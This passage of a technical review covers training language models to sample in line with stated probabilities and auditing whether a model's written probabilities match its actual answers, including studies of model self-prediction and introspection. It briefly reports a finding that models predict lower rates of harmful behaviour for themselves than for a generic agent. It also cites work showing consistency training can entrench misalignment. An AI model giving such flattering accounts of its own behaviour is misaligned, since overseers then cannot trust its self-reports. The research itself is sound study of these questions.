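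A few absurd answers inflate the error of some models before training. When asked for a draw from a distribution with a mean of 1, GPT-OSS-20B once returned a number on the order of 10³¹. Baldelli and colleagues report the median over families to limit the effect of such answers, but the answers still roughly doubled this model's starting error. Part of its improvement may therefore come from no longer producing them.

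Arabi and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with the witness advantage. The 80 training targets came from five families, including biased coins, and a run took about an hour on one GPU. One prompt describes a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. The untrained model gave heads a probability of 0.678, and the trained model gave it 0.041. This is still about eight times the target, but the total variation distance fell from 0.673 to 0.036.

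They compared the witness advantage with cross-entropy on the training targets, on new parameters for the same families, and on 100 targets from five new families. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU and the ability to follow checkable instructions with IFEval.

| Measure | Before training | Cross-entropy | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median excess TV, training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
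| Median excess TV, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| Median excess TV, new families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU accuracy | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval accuracy | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

(The first two rows leave out the Zipf family, in which a few outcomes are common and many are rare.)

Training with cross-entropy fitted familiar kinds of distribution more closely, while training with the witness advantage did slightly better on new families and hardly changed the two general scores. Both left a large error on the new families. Four untrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters did no better on those families than the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, so size alone did not help in this range.

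The improvement on new families was also uneven. On the logarithmic series, which has a similar shape to the geometric distributions in the training set, the witness advantage cut the excess TV from 0.606 to 0.139. On the distribution of the number of boxes left empty after balls land in them at random, the excess TV rose slightly, from 0.615 to 0.623.

A control run by Arabi and colleagues shows that a pooled score can be misleading. They trained one model on a single geometric distribution and another on all 80 targets, with prompts in the same format as the test. The first scored 0.397 on the 100 new targets and the second only 0.447. But the first model did worse than the untrained model on two of the five families, and on other geometric distributions it did not follow the parameter in the prompt. It had learned one shape that happened to suit many of the test targets. A fair test of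 sampling therefore needs targets varied enough that a model cannot score well without following the prompt.

### More variety is not enough

The untrained model was too random on the coin with probability 0.005, so a method that only makes answers more varied would not help. Arabi and colleagues tried one such method, which rewarded valid answers and added a bonus for entropy. It raised the median excess TV from 0.477 to 0.663 on the training targets outside the Zipf family.

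The other comparisons mostly match the theory behind the witness advantage. When each subgroup of rollouts was scored as a whole, the median TV on the same targets stayed at 0.55. Rewarding only the direction of each error worked about as well as the witness advantage except on Zipf targets, where the median TV ended at 0.60 instead of 0.10. On the new families, however, the subgroup score removed 25% to 31% of the excess TV, depending on group size, compared with 34% to 39% for the witness advantage, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped at every group size. The benefit of scoring each answer separately is therefore clear only on distributions like those in training.

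Preference tuning did worse still in a study of social attributes. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, asked four open models for the gender, race or sentiment to go with an occupation. The target was an even split or, for gender only, sometimes the real proportions in British or American employment statistics. They measured the average absolute error over the categories, which for two genders equals the total variation distance.

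The paper's own method adds a token for each category, and the model outputs one of these tokens before writing its reply. A KL loss fits the token's probability to the target, and a second loss trains the model to write a reply that agrees with the token. The errors in the table are averages over four models and six sets of targets.

| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.25 |
| Request that includes the target percentages | 0.28 |
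| Supervised training on replies in the target proportions | 0.13 |
| DPO on pairs of replies | 0.32 |
| Category tokens with the two losses | 0.10 |

When the target was an even gender split, every model trained with DPO had an error of exactly 0.50, meaning it gave only one gender for each occupation. This happened even though men and women were preferred equally often in the training pairs. Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to DPO's tendency to converge on one best reply. Preference tuning can therefore remove variety even when the judgments are balanced, although the comparison of OLMo-2 checkpoints suggests that the effect is usually less extreme.

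The answers to plain requests also exaggerated real differences. Women make up 21% of American software developers in the employment statistics, but they appeared in only 8% of the answers, 2% after ordinary supervised training and none after DPO.

### Prompts that leave the probabilities out

A program can sample from a stated table, so transfer to prompts without probabilities matters more. It is also closer to the training proposal.

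Arabi and colleagues trained the same small Qwen model to draw a ball from an urn of coloured balls and to answer opinion questions as someone from a given country. Each task had at most six options, and the training prompts stated the target probabilities. The test included new urns and questions, versions of both tasks without the stated probabilities, and a task not used in training, about the book preferences of demographic groups.

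| Test | Qwen 1.5B before training | Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen 1.5B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn draws | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| National opinions | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Book preferences | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Urns and opinions, probabilities removed | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The figures are median excess TV, averaged over three runs for the trained model. Depending on the run, training removed 61% to 72% of the error on book preferences and 56% to 69% when the prompt left out the probabilities.

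The experiment in the last row is closest to the proposal, because the model had to supply the proportions itself. But its result combines two abilities, since the model can calculate an urn's probabilities from the balls listed in the prompt but has to know something about the country to answer an opinion question. The improvement could come mostly from the urns, or from spreading answers more evenly across the options in the opinion questions, which often brings a collapsed model closer to people's answers without any added knowledge. Reporting the two tasks separately and comparing the results with a baseline of equal percentages would distinguish these explanations.

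Arabi and colleagues also tested outputs that the model has to construct. The model receives the names of a parent and its children, but not a list of possible pairs, and has to name two siblings, with each pair equally likely. Training cut the excess TV by 35% and 39% in two runs. In the first run, the median share of possible pairs that appeared at least once in 500 draws rose from 71% to 93%.

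#### Open-ended requests

Baldelli and colleagues trained their models only on numbers, but the models also gave more varied answers to 102 short requests, such as to name a city, an animal or a food. For Qwen3-14B trained with soft targets, the average number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose from 3.5 to 536, and the share of different answers among 100 replies rose from 11% to 49%. This share rose significantly for eight of the 12 models with both training methods.

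The share of different answers fell for Qwen3-0.6B and both Llama models. With soft targets, Llama-3.2-3B spread its first-token probability over 86 tokens instead of 29, yet its share of different answers dropped from 36% to 19%. A wider spread at the first token therefore does not guarantee more varied answers.

Increasing variety can also lower quality. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended requests, collects ten replies to each prompt, groups those that are essentially the same and gives credit only for the quality of the first reply in each group. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 3.39 to 4.10 with soft targets, and eight of the 12 models improved with both methods. GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct replies after training, but they were so much worse that its score fell from 3.79 to 2.18.

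After training, most models spread the correct answer more evenly across the four positions when they wrote medical multiple-choice questions. But when trained with soft targets, seven models produced fewer questions in a readable format, so the balanced answers sometimes came from far fewer usable questions.

#### Variety in the wrong proportions

Training can make a model's answers more varied without putting them in the right proportions. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B-chat on six kinds of random choice, including names, countries and dates, then asked it for 1,000 biographies of fictional people. The original model named 284 of its characters Evelyn, made 966 of them women and gave 764 of them a birth year of 1985. After training, there were 11 Evelyns, 762 women and 211 people born in 1985.

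The training had made the answers more varied, but they still included about three women for every man or non-binary person. A second model was trained on 210 combinations of attributes with roughly balanced genders, birth years and birthplaces. It generated 487 women, 478 men and 34 non-binary people. General training in random choice reduced repetition, but correcting an attribute's proportions required a target for that attribute.

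Even a specific target may not work in longer text. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a story about a day in the life of someone with a given occupation, their method barely changed the gender balance of the characters. With an even gender split as the target for British occupations, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's error was 0.34 both before and after training. The same method cut the error from 0.31 to 0.05 when the request was for the gender alone. Sentiment in stories was easier to control, and the smaller Qwen model's error fell from 0.30 to 0.13. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer.

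These results make it seem less likely that training a model to sample from short lists would fix the proportions in its open-ended writing. The training does seem to increase variety, at least in medium-sized and large models.

### Costs to other abilities

Arabi and colleagues' cross-entropy run lowered the model's scores by 10 points on MMLU and 23 on IFEval. This is the largest reported decline in other abilities, but it may be weak evidence about cross-entropy itself, because they trained all the model's weights at five times the learning rate of the witness runs, used no penalty for moving away from the original model, and did not tune the procedure to preserve other abilities. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of loss but kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights for at most 50 steps. They found little change on MT-Bench, a test of writing and reasoning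 in conversation.

The training on urns and opinions that produced the witness advantage also lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.1 points, more than chance would explain, while IFEval scores stayed within their normal range. Arabi and colleagues did not test arithmetic, where Baldelli and colleagues found the clearest loss.

Baldelli and colleagues also trained only added weights, yet most of their models lost some ability. Eight of the 12 models had a lower combined score on five short benchmarks after training, whether trained with soft or hard targets. The other four, all medium-sized or large, improved with at least one type of target. For example, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.68 to 0.72, while GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 0.46 to 0.33 with soft targets and 0.39 with hard ones. The only consistent loss across models was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

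They suggest that the format of the training data may be responsible. Every training answer was a bare number with no reasoning before it, which may have taught the models to answer too briefly on problems that require several steps. A general flattening of the models' probabilities is less likely. It would have made ordinary text harder to predict, but with soft targets, 11 of the 12 models predicted text from a range of sources at least as well as before.

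Jiang and colleagues' method, by contrast, barely reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's arithmetic accuracy, from 81.4% to 81.1% on GSM8K, although its IFEval score fell from 67.6% to 65.2%. The four studies show that a developer should test arithmetic and instruction-following after any such training, and test reasoning models with their reasoning switched on. Because the studies differ in models, data, learning rates and length of training, comparing them doesn't reveal which loss function is safest.

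### Whose probabilities the models learned

The studies differ in where the target came from and in how much of it the prompt revealed.

| Study | Source of the target | What the training prompt contained |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Equal shares, US birth records or lists the researchers compiled | A request for a random choice |
| Baldelli and colleagues | Mathematical formulas | The name and parameters of the distribution |
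| Arabi and colleagues | Formulas, urn contents and survey results | The distribution, usually with its probabilities |
| Jiang and colleagues | Employment statistics or equal shares | A request about an occupation |

Another related method is Spectrum Tuning (Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), which Arabi and colleagues describe as supervised fine-tuning on samples to cover the whole distribution of valid answers. It therefore trains the model to match the distribution behind the training samples rather than the model's own estimate. Several of Arabi and colleagues' tasks come from the Spectrum Suite, a collection by Sorensen's team.

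No published study appears to have trained a model's samples to match probabilities it had stated itself. Lin and colleagues did the reverse, training GPT-3's written confidence to match its measured accuracy.

The results for known targets cannot simply replace the missing experiment, because a model may fail to state usable probabilities. Arabi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write five outcomes with probabilities for each of the 100 targets from new families, and most of its lists were unusable. With one published prompt, the model gave every outcome a probability of zero for 46 targets and listed only impossible outcomes for 14. The median TV was 0.71 for the lists that a program could read, about as large an error as in the model's draws. Some of that error may come from the limit of five outcomes, which cannot cover a target with many more.

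Larger models write much better lists, as the tests of GPT-4o and the survey comparisons showed, so the figure of 0.71 for one small model does not describe written probabilities in general. But the best-documented training success used that small model, whose own estimates would have been a bad guide. The models with good estimates have not had the corresponding training.

Training the same model with the witness advantage improved its sampling but not the probabilities it wrote down. Samples drawn from its written lists had an excess TV of 0.957 after training, compared with 0.945 to 0.959 for single lists before training. This is a small piece of evidence about how training on samples affects what a model writes, but because so many of the lists were unreadable, it is weak evidence about models that can write good ones.

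### An experiment that would test the proposal

A direct test needs a model whose written lists are better than its samples. The open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that Jang and colleagues tested meet this condition on American opinion surveys. The questions should come from surveys with known results, so that researchers can check the lists, but the results must stay out of the prompts and the main training run. The test questions should cover different topics from the training questions, because testing on reworded training questions would reward memorization.

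The main run would take ten lists per question from a frozen copy of the model, average them, and train the model's plain answers to match the average. The studies above suggest that short answers, at least, would then largely match the lists. It is harder to test whether the content of the lists matters, which requires other runs with the same loss and the same amount of training but different targets.

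| Training target | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| The model's own list | This is the proposal |
| Equal percentages | More even answers might explain the whole improvement |
| The model's own percentages, shuffled among the options | The right spread might be enough, even on the wrong options |
| The model's token probabilities, flattened to match the spread of its list | The list might add nothing to the model's existing preferences |
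| Distributions stated in other prompts | General practice at sampling might be enough |
| A list from a stronger model | A better list might matter more than the model's own |
| The real survey results | This shows how much an accurate target could achieve |

The comparison with equal percentages is essential because a collapsed model is easy to improve. Suppose people's answers to a question split 35/30/20/15, the model samples at 90/8/1/1, and its list is 50/30/12/8. Perfect training on the list would cut the total variation distance between the model's answers and people's from 0.55 to 0.15. Training on 25/25/25/25 would also cut it to 0.15, so the improvement on that question would be no evidence that the model's list contained any knowledge.

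The run on stated distributions is also a strong baseline, because Arabi and colleagues' model improved on prompts without probabilities after training on prompts that contained them. If such training works as well as training on the model's own lists, developers can skip the lists and use targets known to be right.

#### What to measure

On the test questions, the researchers would measure the distance between three pairs of distributions. They would compare the new samples with the original list to see whether the training worked, and with people's answers to see whether it helped. They would also compare the original list with a new list from the trained model to see whether the written probabilities have changed. They should report excess TV for any distance estimated from repeated calls.

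Better survey totals can hide a loss of the differences between groups, so the test should also compare those differences with the real ones.

The test should also include factual questions, which should be left out of the training. Accuracy on single replies would show whether a model that has learned to sample survey answers in proportion to its stated probabilities now samples factual answers that way too. Mathematics problems that require long reasoning would show whether the training causes the kind of damage that Kim and colleagues found in self-distillation.

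#### A check before training

The proposal is an example of consistency training, which *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines as any procedure that makes a model's outputs agree across related prompts or sampling methods without labelled answers. Here the related prompts are the request for a list and the plain question. According to the paper, training for agreement can also strengthen bad behaviour. The paper suggests estimating beforehand how agreement relates to misalignment, to predict whether training will help or harm.

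For written probabilities, a simple version of this check needs no training. The researchers would take questions with known results and calculate whether the listed probabilities are closer to the truth than the model's samples are. They would do this separately for each topic and group, because a good average can hide a topic or group where training would do harm. Suppose 8% of the software developers in a model's samples are women, and its list gives 5%. Training the model to match its list would move its answers further from both the real figure of 21% and an even split, even though the measured agreement between list and answers would improve.

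The full experiment would need a modest amount of compute. Each of Arabi and colleagues' runs on urns and opinions took about 2.5 GPU-hours, so 21 runs (seven targets with three random seeds each) would take about 53 GPU-hours for a model of that size. A model five times larger would need perhaps five times as much.

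## Checking whether words and behaviour agree

A developer who has trained a model to sample in line with the probabilities it lists has to show that its answers now match them. This requires enough samples and a rule for deciding which replies give the same answer. The developer also has to be clear about what the listed probabilities describe, because they can match the samples for reasons unrelated to the model's estimates.

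### How many samples are enough

With n independent samples, chance alone gives a perfect sampler of the target q an average TV of approximately

Σ √(q(x)(1 − q(x))) / √(2πn)

For 200 flips of a fair coin, sampling error alone produces an average total variation distance (TV) of about 0.03. Halving this error takes four times as many draws. The error also grows with the number of possible answers. With 200 draws from a uniform distribution over 100 numbers, the average TV is nearly 0.3.

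Averaging over many questions does not remove this error, because a distance is never negative, so the errors cannot cancel. Excess TV subtracts the error, but it subtracts too much when a model is far from its target. In the city example, almost every batch of 100 replies would have too many Lisbons and too few of the other two cities. Chance would then raise the measured distance as often as it lowered it, so the average would be the true 0.45, and subtracting 0.05 would give a slightly low figure.

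Small samples also make a test easy to pass. A coin that lands heads 53% of the time averages 106 heads in 200 flips, which is well within the normal range for a fair coin. Detecting the difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 2,200 flips. A result of "no significant difference" after 200 calls is therefore weak evidence that a list and the samples agree.

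Rare answers need the most calls. An answer with probability p appears at least once in n runs with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 runs. Estimating that probability with a standard error of one fifth of its value takes about 25,000 runs. An answer that never appears in 200 runs could still have a probability of up to about 1.5%.

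If the answers are short and the weights are public, a researcher can avoid sampling error by adding up the model's probabilities. Arabi and colleagues did this for 27 of their training targets, each with at most 12 outcomes. The median total variation distance was 0.37 before training with the witness advantage and 0.09 afterwards.

All these figures assume independent samples, so each call needs a fresh conversation. When Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its previous random digits, it produced each digit about equally often but tended to jump away from the one it had just given. When they showed it only the last digit, successive answers were strongly correlated. The totals from such a sequence can look right even when the next answer is partly predictable.

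### Grouping free text by meaning

Hu and colleagues point out that repeated sampling can still estimate how often each meaning occurs when nobody can list the possible replies. But sorting the replies by meaning introduces its own errors. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) treat the sorting rule as part of the definition of the answer distribution, so a model can be well calibrated under one rule and badly under another.

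Suppose a model lists Lisbon at 75% and Porto at 25%, and in 100 replies it names Lisbon 40 times, Alfama (a district of Lisbon) 20 times, Sintra (a nearby town) 15 times and Porto 25 times.

| Rule for grouping the replies | Resulting shares | TV from the list |
|---|---|---|
| By the place named | Lisbon 40, Alfama 20, Sintra 15, Porto 25 | 0.35 |
| By town | Lisbon 60, Sintra 15, Porto 25 | 0.15 |
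| By region | Lisbon area 75, Porto 25 | 0 |

Merging groups can lower the distance or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. With a single group called "a place in Portugal", any set of replies would match any list. The auditor should therefore fix the grouping rule before collecting the replies, and apply the same rule to the list.

In practice, another language model usually groups the answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) prompts a judge model to sort ten answers by core meaning and ignore expressions of doubt, so "Jupiter" and "I think it's Jupiter" belong in the same group. That is right for counting answers, but an audit of stated confidence should record the hedge separately, because it is part of the model's stated confidence.

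A judge's mistakes matter most for rare answers. If the true shares are Lisbon 95%, Porto 4% and Faro 1%, and the judge labels one in 20 Lisbon replies as Porto, Porto's measured share more than doubles, to almost 9%. More samples would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error, so someone has to check some of the judge's labels by hand.

Dropping replies that fit no declared group can also hide a mismatch. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses the term "unexpressed mass" for the probability outside the declared groups. Suppose a model states 50% for Lisbon, 30% for Porto and 20% for Faro, but 100 replies include 30 for Lisbon, 18 for Porto, 12 for Faro and 40 for other places. If the auditor drops the other places and rescales, the result matches the stated probabilities exactly. With the other places included, the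 total variation distance (TV) is 0.40.

Using the same runs to choose an answer and to measure its frequency adds another error. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the share of the most common answer is too high on average, because chance has usually inflated the count of whichever answer comes first in a small sample. If two answers are equally likely, the more common one takes about 62% of ten runs on average. Choosing the answer from one set of runs and counting it in another brings the average estimate back to 50%. When one answer is more likely, the first set sometimes picks the other, so the second count can fall below the true share of the most likely answer. The two estimates differ most when the leading answers are close in probability, so a large difference can flag hard questions.

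### When the model reasons first

For a model that reasons before it answers, the token probabilities at the final answer say little about how its answers vary. Gu and colleagues note that the reasoning may already have settled on one option, so they read token probabilities only with reasoning switched off, and otherwise counted sampled answers. The probability of answer x is an average over every possible course of reasoning r:

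P(x) = Σ P(r) P(x | r)

A researcher can estimate it by averaging the final token probabilities, but this still needs many separate runs.

Reasoning also makes it harder for a model's probabilities to reflect, in advance, the answers it will give. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, and checked whether the share of samples with the most common meaning matched how often that meaning was correct. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated.

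Their explanation is that pretraining removes errors that are easy to correct. If a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where 70% of its samples agree, lowering the probability of the majority answer on those questions would improve its predictions of text. But the model can make that correction only if it can predict, before it writes the first word, how its samples will be distributed across answers. It often can when the answer is short, but it may not be able to predict the result of a long calculation without doing it. Besides these experiments, the theory is supported by a proof of one step and partial evidence for the others.

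Written lists have the same problem. A list that a model writes without reasoning may describe its immediate answers better than the answers it reaches after reasoning. An auditor should therefore collect the samples with the reasoning setting that users will have, and report which setting produced the list.

### What a written probability reports

"Lisbon 50%" can answer at least four questions, and each calls for a different check.

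| Question to the model | What an accurate list would match |
|---|---|
| What share of visitors to Portugal go to each city? | Visitor records |
| How would students in Madrid divide if asked to choose one? | A survey of those students |
| In what proportions should 100 replies recommend each city? | A judgment about what the request calls for |
| If I ask you 100 times, how often will you name each city? | The model's own samples |

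Only the last question is about the model's behaviour, and its answer is a poor training target. A model that names Lisbon in 95 of 100 runs should answer 95/4/1, and training it towards that list would change nothing. The proposal needs a list that describes something other than the model's current behaviour. After training, accurate answers to the last two questions should match.

Models do not always separate what a speaker believes from what is true. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely the speaker thought the event was. Seven of the ten translated the phrases into numbers much as people do. But the models' numbers depended far more than people's did on whether the statement was true, although the question concerned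 only the speaker's belief. A model's estimate of what students in Madrid would say may likewise partly reflect its own opinion.

One precaution is to ask all four questions in separate conversations. If the model gives 50/30/20 every time, even though visitor records and its own samples differ widely, the list is probably a stock response to requests for percentages about Portuguese cities.

### Can a model predict its own answers?

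*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes early tests in which Laine and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, could to some extent predict their own replies to hypothetical prompts. But when two decision rules fitted a situation equally well, the models were only slightly better than chance at predicting which rule they would follow.

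In 2024 Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict features of their own replies, such as the second character, without producing the reply. They also trained other models on the same facts about each model's behaviour. Each model still predicted its own replies better than the others did, and the team concluded that models have privileged access to information about themselves that an outside observer of their behaviour lacks.

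*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without fine-tuning them. In one task, a model had to name a particular word near the start of its upcoming reply, with no reasoning allowed. The models succeeded 38% to 60% of the time.

Another task was about later choices in 196 ethical dilemmas, selected because three judge models disagreed about them. The procedure produced three distributions over options A and B for each dilemma.

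1. The model reasons step by step and then writes a probability for each option. The average of ten such runs is the outcome to predict, p.
2. Without reasoning, the model predicts which probabilities it would write after reasoning. The average is p′.
3. Without reasoning, the model simply writes its probabilities for the dilemma. The average is p*.

If the model can predict the effect of its own reasoning, KL(p‖p′) should be smaller than KL(p‖p*). For GPT-5.2 it was much smaller. Across the benchmark's tasks, models also predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p-value 0.021).

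The dilemma task is weaker evidence about behaviour than it seems, because it compares what the model writes with a "later choice" that is itself a written probability. A model could write 70/30 every time it reasoned through a dilemma and still pick A whenever someone asked it to choose.

More cautious numbers could also produce the improvement. Suppose the model writes 60/40 after reasoning and 90/10 without it. Measured against the 60/40 answer, the KL divergence is 0.31 for the quick answer but 0.02 for a flat 50/50, which takes no foresight. As with flat survey estimates, the comparison needs an even split as a baseline. Naphade and colleagues found that the prediction prompt spread the model's attention over more of the text, and they conjecture that this broadens its analysis of the dilemma. If so, part of the gain may come from answering the dilemma more carefully.

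### Privileged access or knowledge of similar models

A model can be the best predictor of its own answers without any special access to them. Its guesses about what "a model" would do are shaped by the same training data and habits as its answers, so they fit its own behaviour better than any other model's.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models have privileged access to their own probabilities. They used 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training. They measured which of two sentences or two possible next words each model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should fit its own probabilities better than they fit those of a nearly identical model. The study found no such advantage,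 and the fit depended only on how similar two models were. In the grammar test, even a single model's stated preferences agreed only weakly with its probabilities (a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Lindsey offers a different reading of the dispute, in which models do predict themselves better than they predict others because each has a kind of privileged access to its own learned abstractions. But Lindsey counts this only as self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for reports on a model's current internal state. To test for introspection, Lindsey added the activation pattern of a concept, such as text in capitals, to the model's internal activity. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the added concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings.

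Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such a success shows that a model is aware of its internal states as such. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and four open models still often reported tampering. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Lindsey's experiments on Claude were not open to outsiders, so these results do not settle what happened in them.

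*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the test most relevant to written frequencies. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models behaved in particular ways across nine evaluations, then asked the models to predict those rates. One evaluation, for example, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, in each of many exam subjects. They tested twelve model configurations, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with and without reasoning.

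When models predicted their own behaviour from a description of the situation, the correlation between their predicted and actual rates was 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But the correlation was 0.28 when the same request was about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when other models' predictions about themselves were compared with the target model's actual rates. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers reflect a general theory of AI assistants with a flattering bias.

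Results after fine-tuning are mixed on whether a model has privileged access to itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how each would respond if a prompt changed, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to describe internal features, for example by saying which inputs activate them, described their own features best. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did. The studies test different kinds of self-knowledge, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but not universal or reliable.

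It is also hard for a model to know its own sampling frequencies because the operator can change the temperature without any sign in the prompt. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models did no better than chance at judging whether they had written a text at high or low temperature. A fixed list of probabilities can therefore match a model's samples only at a particular temperature, and an audit should state which one.

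For the training proposal, it does not matter whether an accurate list comes from introspection or from general knowledge. The source matters more when the model predicts its own behaviour after training. General knowledge about assistants does not include how a particular model was recently trained, so predictions based on it may still describe the typical assistant.

### Checks that separate agreement from learned formatting

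A model could pass a simple test by memorizing the training questions, by learning to vary its answers to short requests, or by copying a list still visible in the conversation. Four checks help rule these out.

#### Reworded prompts

The auditor rewords the question, changes the order of any options, and requests a full sentence instead of a bare name. If the model's stated probabilities and its samples no longer agree, the earlier agreement depended on the format. Arabi and colleagues ran a similar check on their unfamiliar distributions, where the test prompts listed the valid outcomes. When they deleted that list, three quarters of the improvement remained, so most of it did not come from copying the listed outcomes.

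Passing shows that the behaviour holds when the wording changes, but a model that spreads its answers evenly on every request would pass too. Failure can also be ambiguous. "Where should I go?" and "Where do most people go?" may call for different answers, so the auditor has to ask the model for a new list for each wording before concluding that the samples are wrong.

#### Unseen domains

Besides covering new topics, the test lists should vary in how they spread probability across the options. If they are all close to 50/30/20, a model that has learned only that pattern will score well on every list. Including lists such as 96/3/1 or 25/25/25/25 shows whether the model has learned more than that.

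Success on new topics makes memorization unlikely, but it does not show that the lists are accurate there.

#### Targets changed after training

In this test, the auditor changes a detail that should alter the proportions, such as adding red balls to an urn or telling the model that the traveller has already seen Lisbon. The stated probabilities and the samples should both shift, and by similar amounts. A model that still answers 50/30/20 has learned a fixed answer. The size of the shift matters as much as its direction, because GPT-4o's single answer changed from A to B when the percentages were swapped, but it never produced a mix of the two in the stated proportions.

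A stricter test is to change the model's behaviour with further training and check whether its descriptions of that behaviour change to match. Plunkett and colleagues, whose study Lindsey describes, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from general knowledge of AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar got a less favourable result when they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training could improve predictions of that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

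If a model's stated probabilities and its samples shift together, this shows that both respond to the same information. Whether they shift by the right amount can be checked only when the correct new proportions are known. They are known for draws from an urn, but how much less often a model should suggest Lisbon to someone who has been there is a matter of opinion.

#### Statements elicited in a separate context

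The list and the samples should come from separate conversations. Otherwise, the model can copy the list's proportions or choose an answer to fit them, or it can count its earlier answers and report the tally as a prediction. Plunkett and colleagues' models reported their weights without seeing their own choices, so counting can't explain those reports.

Singh and colleagues note that even this result may reflect stored facts about the model rather than monitoring of its decisions as they happen. Separation also does not prevent trivial agreement, so the auditor still has to compare the new list with the one from before training.

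#### When no true distribution exists

For an urn or a survey question, the auditor can add a comparison with the correct proportions, but weekend suggestions have no correct proportions. The four checks can show that a model's suggestions follow its list, that both stay stable when only the wording changes, and that both change when the traveller's situation changes. Two models could pass all four checks equally well even if one listed 50/30/20 and the other 20/50/30. Choosing between those lists requires a judgment about what travellers would want, which the developer could make by asking some of them.
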